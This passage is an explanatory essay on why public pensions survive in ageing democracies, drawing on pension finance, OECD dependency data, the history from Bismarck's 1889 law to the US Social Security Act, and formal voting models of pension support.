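# Why pensions for the non-working elderly survive in aging democracies

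## How public pensions work and the reasons offered for their survival

A public pension is an income that a state pays to people above a set age, usually for the rest of their lives. Every rich democracy has one, and it is often the largest item in the social budget. The average cost is 8.1% of GDP, up from 6.7% in 2000, and about 18% of all government spending, according to *Public expenditure on pensions* by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compiles comparable statistics on its 38 mostly rich member countries. Most recipients no longer work, and current workers provide most of the money. Forecasters have warned for decades that this arrangement could not survive an ageing population, but it has so far.

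### Pay-as-you-go finance

Most public pensions are pay-as-you-go, meaning the government uses contributions or taxes from today's workers to pay today's retirees and keeps little or no reserve. A funded pension instead invests each worker's contributions to pay for that worker's own retirement.

If every worker earns the same wage and contributes 20% of it, three workers per retiree fund a pension worth 60% of the wage. If the number of workers per retiree falls to two, the same contribution funds a pension of only 40% of the wage. To keep the pension at 60%, each worker would have to pay 30%.

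The general rule takes one line. Write $c$ for the contribution rate, $W$ and $R$ for the numbers of workers and retirees, $w$ for the average wage and $p$ for the average pension. Money in equals money out when $c\,w\,W = p\,R$, so

$$c = \frac{R}{W} \times \frac{p}{w}.$$

A government with a growing number of retirees can raise $c$, let $p/w$ fall, or hold down $R/W$ by having people retire later. In the example, a quarter of the retirees would have to go back to work to restore the ratio of three to one. The government can also bring in money from outside the scheme. COR (2026), the official council that monitors French pensions, puts the French system's 2025 income at €417 billion, of which only €277 billion came from contributions on earnings. Earmarked taxes and the state budget supplied most of the rest.

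Social Security, the US public pension, illustrates the formula. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) states the same identity in words (OASDI, the programme's formal name, stands for old-age, survivors and disability insurance). In 2025 there were 38 beneficiaries per 100 workers, and the programme's cost for 2026 is 15.4% of taxable pay, which implies an average benefit of about 40% of average taxable earnings. For 2085 the trustees project 54 beneficiaries per 100 workers and a cost of 20.5%, which implies a benefit of about 38%, so practically the whole increase in cost comes from $R/W$. There were 3.9 workers for each beneficiary in 1966, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Social Security Will Be Depleted By 2032, and Other Takeaways*; there are 2.6 now, and the trustees expect 1.9 by 2075.

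### Ageing and spending in six countries

The usual measure of this pressure is the dependency ratio, the number of people of pension age per person of working age. The OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio* gives the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people aged 20 to 64. The table shows these ratios beside the spending projections in the OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure*, which draw on the European Commission for EU members and on national estimates elsewhere.

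| | People 65+ per 100 aged 20–64, 1994 | 2024 | 2054 | Pension spending, % of GDP, 2023–24 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 27.0 | 42.0 | 76.6 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| France | 25.3 | 40.2 | 53.4 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| Germany | 24.1 | 39.8 | 59.7 | 10.2 | 11.0 |
| Japan | 22.6 | 54.9 | 80.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Denmark | 25.2 | 36.2 | 47.4 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| United States | 21.0 | 30.8 | 42.9 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
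| OECD average | 20.8 | 32.6 | 55.2 | 8.8 | 10.0 |

The US spending figure covers only Social Security; a broader OECD count, which uses different definitions, comes to 7.3%. The ratio is a little crude because it groups people by age, regardless of whether they work. About a quarter of people aged 65 to 69 across the OECD are in work, while more than half of Italians aged 60 to 64 are out of work or retired (OECD, 2025).

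The table shows only a loose link between the age of a country's population and its pension spending. Japan has by far the oldest population of the six countries but spends less than Germany, probably because of an automatic rule that adjusts Japanese pensions to life expectancy and the number of contributors, according to the OECD's *Old age pensions*. Denmark's spending falls as its population ages. Italy's spending climbs to 17.2% of GDP in 2035, then drops to 13.7% by 2060, when its population will be much older than it is today.

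These projections are probably optimistic. They assume that governments will carry out cuts they have already legislated, but France has just suspended part of its 2023 rise in the pension age. They also depend on birth rates, which forecasters have long overestimated. According to the OECD's *Recent pension reforms*, the United Nations expected in 1994 that OECD countries would have about 2.0 children per woman in 2025, and the current estimate is 1.46. The newest national projections already assume lower birth rates. COR has cut its assumption for France from 1.8 children per woman to 1.45, and now projects pension spending of 14.2% of GDP in 2045 and 15.3% in 2070. The American trustees cut theirs from 1.90 to 1.75, and the Social Security Administration now projects that the programme's cost will rise from 5.3% of GDP in 2026 to a peak of about 6.9% in 2084.

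### Two meanings of durability

Whether pensions have "survived" depends on whether one measures spending or benefit generosity. Pension spending is the total a country pays out, usually as a share of GDP. Benefit generosity is what the average retiree receives, usually relative to average wages. Generosity can fall for decades while spending rises.

France is perhaps the clearest case. COR projects that pension spending will take a larger share of national income in 2070 than now, and that the average pension will keep growing after inflation. Yet the average living standard of retirees would fall from 100.2% of that of the whole population in 2023 to 90.3% in 2070. This is largely because the main private-sector scheme's rule for yearly increases, called indexation, raises pensions in payment with prices, while wages grow faster than prices. Defenders and critics of the system could both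 quote these projections accurately. The French decline also starts from a high level. People over 65 in the average OECD country have about 87% of the average income today, so the decline would bring French retirees down to roughly what is normal elsewhere.

The same thing is happening across Europe. In the European Central Bank's breakdown of the European Commission's projections to 2070, ageing alone would add an average of 6.2 percentage points of GDP to pension spending. Lower pensions relative to wages offset 2.9 points, a smaller share of older people drawing a pension offsets 1.3, and changes in the labour market offset 1.1, leaving a net rise of about 0.9. By a rough calculation from the table, if Italy's spending stays at 15.5% of GDP while its dependency ratio rises from 42 to 77, spending per person over 65 falls by around 45% relative to output per person of working age. Some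 of that fall reflects later retirement (Italians now starting their careers face a pension age of 70 or more) and higher employment, and the rest reflects smaller pensions.

If the number of retirees doubles and the rules stay the same, spending on their pensions roughly doubles too, whether or not politicians fear older voters. So a finding that countries with more old people spend more on pensions mostly reflects the number of retirees and is little evidence of their political power. To test whether that power explains why pensions last, researchers need to look at how generous pensions are. They also need to separate current retirees from future ones, because the OECD attributes part of the slow growth in spending to cuts that governments have legislated for future retirees, and people already drawing a pension may lose nothing.

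### Why survival needs explaining

Three-quarters of people in their late sixties have left paid work, and the share is higher at older ages. They may look after grandchildren or a sick spouse, but they produce little for the market, and an employer or a tax office gains nothing in the short run by keeping them content. The people who pay for their pensions can vote, and the demographers Sanderson and Scherbov observe that voters can always change the parameters of a public pension system, whatever its design. Past contributions give retirees no economic protection, because the government has already spent them on other people's pensions.

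Governments have often been harder on other people who do not work than on pensioners. In 1996 the United States ended the entitlement of poor families with children to federal cash aid and offered time-limited help instead, but left Social Security pensions alone. The July 2025 tax and spending law added a temporary tax deduction for people over 65, which will reduce the tax they pay on their pensions. It also introduced a work requirement for many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

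European countries differ considerably in how much of their social spending goes to the elderly. *Europe’s Youth Protests Expose Welfare States Tilted Towards the Old* (Hemerijck and Mushövel, 2026) puts the share at two-thirds in Italy, more than half in France and about a third in Denmark. France and Denmark spend similar amounts per head and have fairly similar dependency ratios, so age structure cannot account for much of the gap between them. These shares describe a single moment, however, and don't establish that France or Italy took money from the young to pay the old. Pensions have also been cut, as the figures above show, so the puzzle is why payers with the power to end the transfer, or to cut it steeply for current recipients, so rarely do so.

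### Five supports

Writers on pensions have offered several answers, which reduce to five supports, a support being a reason that keeps pensions in place.

The most familiar explanation is that old people are numerous and parties compete for their votes. Sanderson and Scherbov (2007), in *A Near Electoral Majority of Pensioners*, forecast that with the pension age fixed at 65, people of pension age would grow from 22% of Japan's voting-age population in 2000 to 46% in 2050, from 20% to 39% in Germany, and from 17% to 29% in the United States. These forecasts have held up well so far. They gave 34% for Japan in 2020, and the OECD's ratio implies about 35% of Japanese adults in 2024. Sanderson and Scherbov also estimated how far the person of median age is from a pension, as a stand-in for the median voter, whose choice wins a simple majority vote. In Japan that person was about 16 years away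 in 2000 and would be 2.4 years away in 2050. Changing who votes would make only a modest difference. Letting German parents cast a vote for each of their children would lower the pension-age share in 2050 from 39% to 33%. But retirees fall short of a majority in all three countries, so senior votes can explain pensions only if retirees have allies, most obviously people in their fifties. If senior votes were the main cause, the generosity of pensions would rise with the share of older voters, pensions would be small where the old are few or cannot vote, and retirees who lost their voting power would soon lose their income.

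One explanation is that family ties give workers a reason to support pensions. A worker who votes to halve pensions may have to make up his own mother's lost income. A public pension spares him that expense by spreading the cost of long-lived parents over everybody. Retirees also pass money to younger relatives. COR notes that French retirees hold more wealth than other households on average, and that many keep saving, partly to leave an inheritance. If this explanation is right, support should be strongest among workers whose parents are alive and depend on a pension, and the old and the young should disagree less than their individual finances would suggest. Recipients with no relatives among the payers would be very vulnerable to cuts, however many of them there were.

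Earned entitlement is the moral belief that retirees are owed a pension because they worked and contributed. The belief seems to hold even though their contributions were spent long ago. If it is the main reason pensions survive, voters should defend pensions tied to a work record more firmly than means-tested help for equally poor old people, and should accept cuts for people who paid in little. The number of recipients should hardly matter. A basic pension based on residence, such as Mexico's, should be more vulnerable to cuts.

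Another explanation is that payers expect to grow old themselves. Most people never expect to be disabled or unemployed for long, but nearly everyone expects to be old, so voting against pensions means voting against their own later income (whatever return their contributions earn, which varies a lot with age). If this explanation is right, support should grow as retirement approaches and weaken among people who doubt that the system will last. Payers should also be less willing to support a group that is closed to new members, because they could never hope to join it. Many people do doubt that they will get much from the system. COR cites a 2020 survey in which nearly half of French people under 34 expected no pension at all or a very small one. If expecting a pension were the main reason for support, the system should be losing the support of these young people.

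Legal protection comes from statutes, constitutions and court rulings. A pension law stays in force until a majority changes it, and courts in some countries treat pensions people have already built up as a right or a form of property. If legal protection were the main reason pensions survive, pensions already being paid would hold firm even against a majority that wanted to cut them, and they would differ between countries according to the strength of the courts. They would also fall wherever the law requires it, as it does in the United States. Social Security's trustees expect its combined reserves to run out in 2034 (2032 for the old-age fund alone), after which the programme could pay only 83% of scheduled benefits under present rules. If Congress prevents that cut, something other than legal protection will have preserved those pensions.

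The supports for pensions depend on one another. Voters elect the people who write pension laws, and older voters may win younger allies because many people believe retirees earned their money. History, voting models, spending comparisons and groups that lacked one or more supports indicate how pensions fare when a support is weak or missing, which helps to separate the effects of each. Surveys, experiments and referendums help explain why people agree to pay for pensions, while reform laws and court rulings show whom governments spare when money runs short.

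## The historical record: state pensions from Bismarck to the New Deal

Germany passed the first national old-age insurance law in 1889, when only about one German in twenty was over 65. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, needed parliament to pass his laws but held office at the emperor's pleasure. He worried about the labour movement. In 1878 his government outlawed most activities of the socialist party and the trade unions, and a few years later it added social insurance to the repression. Bismarck said in 1881 that he aimed to "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed" (quoted in Kersting 2025, *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*). The same year, the emperor told parliament that people unfit for work through age or disability had "a legitimate claim" to more help from the state (English translation in *German History in Documents and Images*). Health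 insurance came first, in 1883, then accident insurance, and pensions last.

### Germany's law of 1889

In the 1930s the Committee on Economic Security, which drafted Roosevelt's pension bill, studied Germany's system to learn how a similar scheme had fared over four decades. Its *Financial History of the Workers' Invalidity, Old-Age, and Survivors' Insurance of Germany* reports that the law covered nearly all wage earners. Workers and employers split a contribution of about 2% of wages equally, and the state added a flat 50 marks a year to every pension. The German drafters had considered an equal three-way split, which popular accounts such as Deutschlandmuseum's *The origin of statutory retirement insurance* describe as the actual arrangement. They dropped it because a subsidy of one third of each pension would have given most to the best-paid workers. In total the state paid about a third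 of the cost, and as much as 40% in the early years, when workers had earned little pension of their own.

The Social Security Administration's *Otto von Bismarck* notes that the German pension age was originally 70, that Germany lowered it to 65 only in 1916, and that Bismarck was 74 when the pension law passed. The persistent story that Germany chose 65 because it was his age is therefore wrong. A worker normally needed 1,200 weeks of contributions, less 47 weeks for every year he was past 40 when the scheme began. For anyone who was then 66 or older, the deduction removed the whole requirement. A 70-year-old who had held an insurable job for the previous three years could therefore draw a full pension after paying in for one week.

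Even so, few people drew a pension. The scheme insured 10.7 million people in 1893, but it started with slightly over 100,000 pensioners and had only about a million by 1914. Most of the money went to invalids, meaning people who had lost two-thirds of their earning capacity. In the province of East Prussia, new invalidity pensions outnumbered new old-age pensions by 2,366 to 2,133 in 1893, according to the official statistics in *Invaliditäts- und Alters-Versicherung*. The Deutschlandmuseum attributes the small numbers to an average life expectancy of 40. That is almost certainly life expectancy at birth, which infant deaths pulled down. A worker who had reached 40 had a much better chance of living to 70 than that figure suggests.

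Germany's 1889 old-age pension averaged about 28% of the average wage, and its drafters meant it to supplement the earnings of people who were still working. People who could no longer work applied for the higher invalidity pension. The law was therefore not meant to support healthy people who had stopped working. Germany began doing so in 1922, when the Weimar Republic, the democracy that followed the First World War, gave everyone who reached 65 the full invalidity pension, whether or not they could still work.

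The law passed by 20 votes. The Social Democrats, the left-liberals and most of the Catholic Centre party voted against it, according to *Gesetz über die Invaliditäts- und Altersversicherung vom 22. Juni 1889*, by the trade-union history Gewerkschaftsgeschichte. *Deutscher Reichstag*, a report in the Halle newspaper *Saale-Zeitung*, covers the debate on 18 May. Staudy, a conservative, feared that the cost to farmers could reach 140% of the land tax. Kardorff, who supported the bill, argued that charity on the big estates was inadequate and that old workers were often thrown out of their homes once they could not work. He denied that the bill was an election question and said he would vote for it even if his side lost some seats. Bismarck told the house that the law would not make social democracy disappear, but that it was a step towards contentment and would ease the government's conscience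 if it came to a fight.

Bismarck did take votes into account, but they were the votes of workers of all ages. The old poor had little electoral weight. Men over 25 could vote in Reichstag elections, a broad franchise for the period, but the law excluded anyone on poor relief.

The policy probably did not win workers over, at least at first. Kersting tested this on health insurance, leaving out pensions because they came too late for a clean comparison. About 35% of Prussian blue-collar workers already had health cover through a firm, a guild or a mine, so the effect of the 1883 law on coverage varied widely between constituencies. Across seven elections from 1874 to 1890, and allowing for the share of blue-collar workers, the socialist vote grew more where the law insured more people for the first time. An increase of one standard deviation in new coverage corresponds to around 80% of the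 party's average gain between the elections just before and just after the reform. Kersting's explanation is that the socialists kept the credit for social reform, partly by becoming more moderate. He had to estimate some of the earlier coverage, and the study is limited to Prussia, but the result suggests that handing out benefits does not always win a government votes. In 1890 the socialists won more votes than any other party, and Bismarck lost his post.

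The scheme gained defenders from among its opponents. The Social Democrats opened offices to help workers claim their pensions, and they campaigned against "hunger pensions" that were too small to live on. By 1914, according to *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008), tens of thousands of workers and social democrats held positions in the insurance funds, the labour courts and similar bodies. Parliament passed the amendments of 1899 and 1911 by huge majorities. A party and its officials had acquired a stake in running the system and making it more generous, and none of this depended on how many pensioners there were.

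Diebolt (2025), in *Bismarck et la fabrique du système de retraite*, describes Germany's pension scheme as financially fragile from the start. Judging by the Committee on Economic Security's figures, the early trouble lay in the farming regions, whose young workers had left for the cities, while the total reserve grew faster than forecast and passed 2 billion marks by 1913. Inflation between 1914 and 1923 destroyed all but 15.5% of it. From 1922 pensioners had to pass a needs test and received what amounted to poor relief, and in 1924 the government paid flat pensions with no credit for pre-war contributions. The following April it restored that credit, although most of the reserve was gone. Pressure from the labour movement then raised pensions to more than three times their pre-war level.

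This is a striking case of earned entitlement, since the state honoured past contributions even though the money was gone. But organised labour was strong in the parliament of the 1920s and may have forced the issue, whether or not anyone thought pensioners had earned the money. Past contributions offered less protection in the Depression, when the government cut every pension in payment by 72 marks a year, as much as the whole state subsidy. In 1932 it halved the fixed part of the pension, and the Nazi government then abolished that part but kept the scheme. The scheme survived war, hyperinflation and two changes of regime, but its benefits were far less secure.

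### Pensions paid from taxes

Denmark chose a different model in 1891, and New Zealand and Britain adopted similar ones in 1898 and 1908. They paid pensions out of taxation, without requiring contributions, and only to old people who could show that they were poor. The pension age was 60 in Denmark, 65 in New Zealand and 70 in Britain. Applicants also had to pass tests of conduct, and Denmark and Britain turned away people who had recently lived on poor relief. New Zealanders had heard of the German alternative. *Old Age Insurance in Germany*, a pamphlet from the library of the politician Sir Robert Stout in the New Zealand Electronic Text Collection (NZETC), describes the German law and mentions that Denmark also had a scheme in operation. France tried both models. *Soziale Sicherung im Alter*, a comparison of old-age provision in France and Germany, lists a French law of 1905 for needy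 people over 70 and an insurance law of 1910 for workers and small tenant farmers.

A tax-financed pension can go to people who are already old, without decades of payroll records, and a means test keeps it cheap. Its recipients cannot point to contributions to justify their claim, though, and taxpayers who will never pass the means test get nothing back. Despite these weaknesses, no government in New Zealand, Denmark or Britain abolished its tax-financed pension. New Zealand still pays its public pension from general taxes and no longer applies a means test. Denmark still pays a tax-financed basic pension. Britain added a contributory pension in the 1920s. Three countries make a small sample, but they show that a pension can last without contributions. The early conduct tests may have partly served as a moral justification in place of contributions, by distinguishing pensioners from paupers.

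Older people's votes explain little here either. Most of Britain's first pensioners were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections in 1908, and neither could a large minority of men. New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893, so most of its old people could vote, but it was a young settler colony with few of them.

### The Depression and the Townsend clubs

The United States came late to state pensions, apart from those the federal government paid to Union veterans of the Civil War. Most old people lived on their wages or were supported by their children, and charity looked after some of the rest. Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's labour secretary, later recalled the old ladies' homes and old couples' homes that volunteers had set up around the country. She said social insurance was not taken seriously until a couple of years before the crash of 1929, and even then by "highbrows,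 not by politicians". During the Depression, people lost savings when banks failed, employers were reluctant to keep older workers, and grown children who had lost their jobs could not support their parents. By the mid-1930s, probably half or more of older Americans depended on someone else to live.

In 1933 Francis Townsend, an elderly California doctor, proposed that the federal government pay $200 a month to every citizen aged 60 or over, when the average wage was about $100 a month, according to the history blog Boat Against the Current (2010). Recipients would have to give up work and spend the money within the month, and a tax on business transactions would fund the payments. The plan was unworkable because there was roughly one person over 60 for every four workers, so the pensions would have cost about half of all wages. Townsend clubs nevertheless spread across the country and claimed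 some two million members.

In this case old people did organise, and politicians took notice. According to the blog, Roosevelt wanted to co-opt the plan with something he thought more feasible, a view common among historians. This fits the timing, because the clubs were growing fast while Congress debated his bill, but it fits the contents of the 1935 Social Security Act less well. Co-Equal, a research organisation that supports congressional staff, describes two main provisions for old age in the Act, Old-Age Insurance for workers, financed by payroll taxes, and federal money for states to help old people with low incomes. People who were already old in 1935 got the means-tested help. The Act set the first monthly insurance pensions for 1942, and Congress later brought the date forward to 1940.

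A law written to satisfy the Townsend clubs would have paid older people much more than the 1935 act did, and would have started immediately. The clubs probably help to explain why Congress acted in 1935 and why it was willing to spend money on the elderly poor. They don't explain the contributory insurance well, since Townsend had not asked for it, and that insurance became today's Social Security. The clubs show that older people could exert pressure even as a small part of the electorate if they cared about one issue more than other voters did, so a theory of senior power based only on their numbers is incomplete.

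Employers were divided over the Social Security Act. Domhoff, a sociologist who studies American elites, argues that a group of moderate business leaders helped create it, while the Chamber of Commerce fought it.

### Roosevelt's payroll tax

Roosevelt's best-known remark about Social Security is that he used a payroll tax so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". *Congress and Social Security* (Wolfensberger 2005) opens with it, alongside the later saying that the programme is the third rail of American politics. The Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum re: Famous FDR Quote*, a note by the agency's historian Larry DeWitt, traces the remark to a single document, a memorandum that Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration, wrote for his own files in the summer of 1941. Gulick, who was then studying taxation at the Treasury, told Roosevelt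 that it had been a mistake to levy payroll taxes in the 1930s. Roosevelt accepted the economic argument but said the taxes were "politics all the way through", intended to give contributors "a legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions.

The historian Arthur Schlesinger first printed the remark in 1958. His footnote listed five sources for a paragraph on several subjects, so some scholars credited the remark to Frances Perkins or to another adviser, Rexford Tugwell, until DeWitt published the full memorandum in 2005.

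The evidence is Gulick's note of a single conversation, six years after the Act. He had no obvious reason to invent a reply that went against his own advice, and the wording is vivid enough to sound like something he had just heard. The date is a bigger problem than Gulick's reliability, because in 1941 Roosevelt was defending an existing tax to someone who wanted it gone, and people in that position often come to believe that they intended its useful consequences from the start. The memorandum is good evidence that Roosevelt believed by 1941 that contributions would protect the programme. It is weaker evidence of what motivated him in 1935, and it does not show that he was right about the effect of contributions.

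Roosevelt's three adjectives match three of the supports: legal protection, earned entitlement and votes. He also said that contributions destroyed the "relief attitude". He may have been too confident that paying the tax creates a right that a court will enforce.

### Ida May Fuller and the first cohorts

Ida May Fuller, a legal secretary from Vermont, received the first monthly Social Security payment in January 1940. She had paid $24.75 in tax on $2,475 of earnings over three years (DeWitt 1996). Her first cheque was for $22.54, so by the second she had received more than she had paid. She lived to 100 and collected $22,888.92, about 925 times her contributions. Her employer had matched those contributions, and prices had nearly quadrupled by her death in 1975, but her benefits still far exceed the contributions after adjusting for either.

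The Economic Policy Institute's *Social Security at 80* explains that Fuller gained so much partly because she lived so long and partly because the system was pay-as-you-go, so it could pay people who had hardly contributed. Germany's one-week pensioners had benefited in the same way fifty years earlier. The Committee on Economic Security had seen from the German debates that unless a scheme builds up a full reserve, the first generation gains at the expense of those who join later. This makes a contributory pension easier to start than it looks, because older workers get a bargain, younger workers are promised a pension later, and many of the people who will bear the cost are too young to object.

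Fuller's case also complicates the idea that pensioners have earned their pensions. She had worked and paid in, but her payments covered only a little over a month of her 35 years of benefits. She was not even sure she was eligible when she stopped at the Social Security office on a whim, remembering the deductions from her pay. If voters thought she had a right to her pension, the size of her contributions can't have been the reason, though her working life or the fact that she had contributed something might have been.

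Ida May Fuller also fits some other explanations poorly. She never married and had no children, so her pension did not relieve a spouse or children of supporting her. Fox Business' *Meet Ida May Fuller* describes her as a staunch Republican who told a reporter in 1970 that she did not think benefits should rise any further. One case proves nothing about pensioners in general, but hers is a reminder that they do not always vote as a bloc for more money.

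### From disputed law to settled programme

Speeches and memoranda like these can show who wanted pensions, what reasons they gave and in what order things happened. They show fairly clearly that the German government acted to contain socialism, and that an economic collapse turned pensions from an academic subject into a political one in the United States. They are much less useful for explaining why pensions lasted, because a founder's motive in 1889 or 1935 does not bind later voters. Nobody can observe Social Security without its payroll tax either, so there is no comparison case for Roosevelt's theory within the United States.

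The record does show how fast opposition faded. In Germany, pension legislation passed by 20 votes at first and by overwhelming majorities ten years later. Kaplan (1994), in *New Deal to New Frontier*, finds that disagreement in the United States was sharpest while the bill was being drafted and diminished in the 1950s as Republicans came to accept the programme. By then almost every source of support had grown. There were more pensioners to vote, more workers with years of contributions behind them, more families relieved of supporting an elderly parent, and a law that both parties had learned to amend. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Sound, Needy, and Patriotic Legislation*, note that the programme's architects expected it to change and that major amendments later extended coverage and increased benefits.

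Elite support for state pensions did not last everywhere. Domhoff writes that in the 1980s the same kind of business moderates who had helped create Social Security began trying to cut it back, and partly succeeded. Public support held up better. By his account, most supporters of the Tea Party, the conservative movement against government spending, still wanted to keep the programme in 2013, regardless of what their allies in Congress proposed.

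## Formal models: when a majority votes for pensions

Since the 1970s economists have built models to explain why a working majority would vote to pay pensions to a retired minority. They write down what each voter would pay and receive, assume that people vote for whatever leaves them better off, and work out which policy wins. *The political economy of social security* (Galasso and Profeta, 2002) surveys this literature. The models can't prove what motivates real voters, but economists have to state every assumption to build them, so a reader can see what pensions depend on in each model and what would remove that support.

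### Browning's middle-aged voter

In 1975 the economist Edgar Browning argued that a democracy will vote for larger pensions than people would choose at the start of their working lives. Past contributions are a sunk cost, so a self-interested voter compares only what he still has to pay with what he will still receive. This comparison becomes more favorable to pensions as he ages.

Suppose a hypothetical country has the same number of people at every age from 20 to 85, and everyone dies at 85. People work until 65, wages and prices never change, and savings earn no interest. Each worker pays one unit a year into a pay-as-you-go pension. There are 45 workers for every 20 retirees, so each retiree gets 45 ÷ 20 = 2.25 units a year, or 45 units over a 20-year retirement.

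The table shows what people of different ages would still pay and receive if the country introduced this pension today and kept it. The last two columns give today's value of those sums, assuming savings earn 2% a year.

| Age at the vote | Still to pay | Still to receive | Value of payments at 2% | Value of pension at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 45 | 29.5 | 15.1 |
| 40 | 25 | 45 | 19.5 | 22.4 |
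| 52 | 13 | 45 | 11.3 | 28.4 |
| 65 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 36.8 |
| 75 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 | 20.2 |

At a zero interest rate, nobody loses. The 20-year-old gets back exactly what he pays, while the 52-year-old, who is the median voter, pays 13 units and gets 45. With interest, the young would be better off without the pension, because they could have invested their contributions for decades. At 2%, the 20-year-old would do twice as well by saving privately. But the break-even age is only about 37, so nearly three-quarters of the electorate still gains. Even at 5%, everyone over about 47 gains, and they are a majority. For the 52-year-old, the pension is equivalent to an investment returning about 8% a year.

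Galasso and Profeta give the general rule for a population with three stages of life (young, middle-aged and old) in which each generation is larger than the one before by a proportion $n$. For every old person there are then $1+n$ middle-aged people and $(1+n)^2$ young ones. A middle-aged voter who pays one unit now, and whose juniors do the same later, gets back

$$(1+n) + (1+n)^2 = (1+n)(2+n)$$

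units in old age. That doubles his money even if the population is not growing. He votes for the pension if this beats what his savings would earn over the same stretch of life. A young voter, who has to pay in twice, earns only $n$ per stage.

Real voters seem to face similar incentives. Galasso calculated the return on pension contributions for the median American voter, aged 44, at several presidential elections, and it was almost always higher than the return on other investments. In *The Young Held to Ransom*, an article for a free-market think tank, Booth (2008) estimated the return in Britain if the government raised the state pension by £2,000 a year and funded it with higher payroll contributions. The median voter would earn 5.8% a year above inflation on the extra contributions, rising to 8.8% by 2050 as the electorate aged. Inflation-proof government bonds paid about 1.6% at the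 time of the article. Booth left out the possibility that higher taxes would discourage work, which would lower these returns somewhat.

That chance is one of the few things that limit the size of the pension. A voter who earns 8% on contributions wants to contribute more until he has moved as much income into old age as he can use, or until taxes reduce work so much that raising them brings in no more revenue.

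In Browning's argument, people vote for pensions mainly because they expect to be old themselves. Retirees supply some of the votes, but workers in their forties and fifties decide the result. Any sense of having earned a pension through past contributions plays no part. The argument fails if these workers doubt that anyone will pay for their pensions when they retire.

### The next generation's vote

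Browning assumed that the country votes once and that the result is permanent, but later electorates can reverse it. Economists call this a commitment problem. In the invented country, 69% of voters are of working age. Suppose a party proposes to suspend pensions for one year and then restore them. Each worker saves one unit and loses no later pension, so the working majority votes for the suspension, and the same proposal can win again the next year. A 52-year-old who foresees this has no reason to start paying into the system.

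In 1982, Hu tried to relax the assumption that today's vote is permanent by letting voters assign a probability to its carrying over to later elections. In the example without interest, the 52-year-old has 13 years of contributions left to pay and would receive a pension worth 45 years of contributions, so he gains if paying in raises his chance of a pension by more than 29 percentage points. A 20-year-old, with all 45 years left to pay, would have to be certain that paying in would secure his pension. Older workers can therefore be quite pessimistic about the system and still have a selfish reason to keep it. But Hu did not explain why a vote today should influence later ones, and Galasso and Profeta object that his voters are not fully rational.

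In 1985 Sjoblom offered an explanation of why selfish voters who could abolish pensions at any election may keep them indefinitely. Cooley and Soares, and Boldrin and Rustichini, later developed it. Suppose each generation of workers pays pensions if every earlier generation paid them, and otherwise pays nothing. A worker then knows that if he refuses to pay, the next generation will refuse him. He pays as long as a life with contributions and a pension is at least as good as a life with neither. The threat is believable because, after a default, the next workers expect no pension whatever they do, so paying the defaulters would only lose them money.

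This rule doesn't by itself make a pension worth having. If the interest rate is higher than the growth rate, someone at the start of his career still does better by saving, so the models need another source of gain. Cooley and Soares use Browning's older voter and add an effect on capital. When people expect a pension they save less, so capital becomes scarcer and earns a higher return. Wages fall, but people who own savings gain. Boldrin and Rustichini rely on this effect alone. In the equilibria they study, the generation that introduces the pension gets the whole gain, and every later one is indifferent between keeping the system and ending it. Galasso and Profeta noted in 2002 that nobody had tested how large the capital effect is. Lancia and Russo (2015), in *Public Education and Pensions in Democracy*, give a good reason to think it is small, because money moves between countries and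 one country's pension policy therefore hardly changes the return on its citizens' savings.

Another weakness of the rule is that almost any contribution rate can last under it, including zero, because if everyone expects the next generation to refuse, it makes sense to refuse now. Voters may also not carry out the punishment. After a default, the middle-aged and the old would gain from starting a new scheme, for Browning's reasons, and that scheme would pay the defaulters. It is unclear whether real electorates punish past defaults at all. During the Depression, the German government cut every pension already being paid. Later workers did not withhold pensions from the generation that had been working at the time of the cuts, though that generation had little say in them.

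The rule also needs a chain of generations with no known end. If workers know that nobody will join the system after them, they gain nothing by paying, so they refuse. The generation before them then expects no pension and also refuses, and so on back to the present generation. Workers again support pensions mainly because they expect to draw one in their own old age, and that motive lasts only while they expect a later generation to pay.

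Some economists have replaced the threat with a legal rule. Hansson and Stuart (1989) treat legislation as a contract among living generations in which the elderly can block any change that would make them worse off. Azariadis and Galasso found that such a veto removes the outcomes in which pensions come and go from one generation to the next. Even the possibility that voters might adopt a veto rules out some of these outcomes. But Galasso and Profeta observe that no constitution gives retirees a formal veto over pension policy. A milder version may be more realistic. Booth cites an argument by Cremer and Pestieau that people who have built up entitlements in a contributory scheme carry more political weight than their numbers suggest.

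In Lancia and Russo's model, the government seeks the votes of working adults and of the old, and taxes workers to pay for schools and pensions. Adults support spending on schools because better-educated successors will earn more and can fund larger pensions. The government does not have to promise those pensions, because the adults know that they will have votes when they are old. The model does not rely on vetoes, affection between generations, or threats, which Lancia and Russo think are a poor description of politics in which voters are anonymous and governments last a few years. It does require both groups to have political power. If retirees lost the vote, there would be no pensions and therefore no selfish reason to educate other people's children, and if only the old counted, they would take the school budget.

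### Low-paid workers and their parents

*A Positive Theory of Social Security* (Tabellini 1990, final version 2000) assumes that today's voters cannot commit future voters to paying pensions. Voters choose only this period's pension and know that their choice will not affect their own future pensions, so a worker who cared only about his own income would vote against it. Tabellini also assumes that parents and children care a little about each other, and that everyone receives the same pension while the tax rises with earnings.

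Suppose the average worker earns 100 and pays a 10% pension tax. Each retiree has three working children, so the flat pension is 30. Suppose also that a worker values a unit of income for her mother one-fifth as much as a unit for herself. A worker who earns 50 pays 5 in tax. Her mother gets 30, which is worth 6 to her, so she votes for the pension. She would not give her mother the 5 directly, because a gift of 5 is worth only 1 to her. A worker on the average wage pays 10 for the same benefit of 6, so she votes against it. Every worker who earns less than 60 votes for it. Retirees are a quarter of the voters here and all support the pension, so it needs the votes of about a third of workers to pass.

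Affection too weak to produce private gifts can therefore sustain a public pension, because the low-paid worker's vote makes better-paid people contribute to her mother's income as well. The same affection would lead a few retirees to vote against their own pensions. In this example, a retiree would do so if her three children each earned more than five times the average, because of the tax they would pay.

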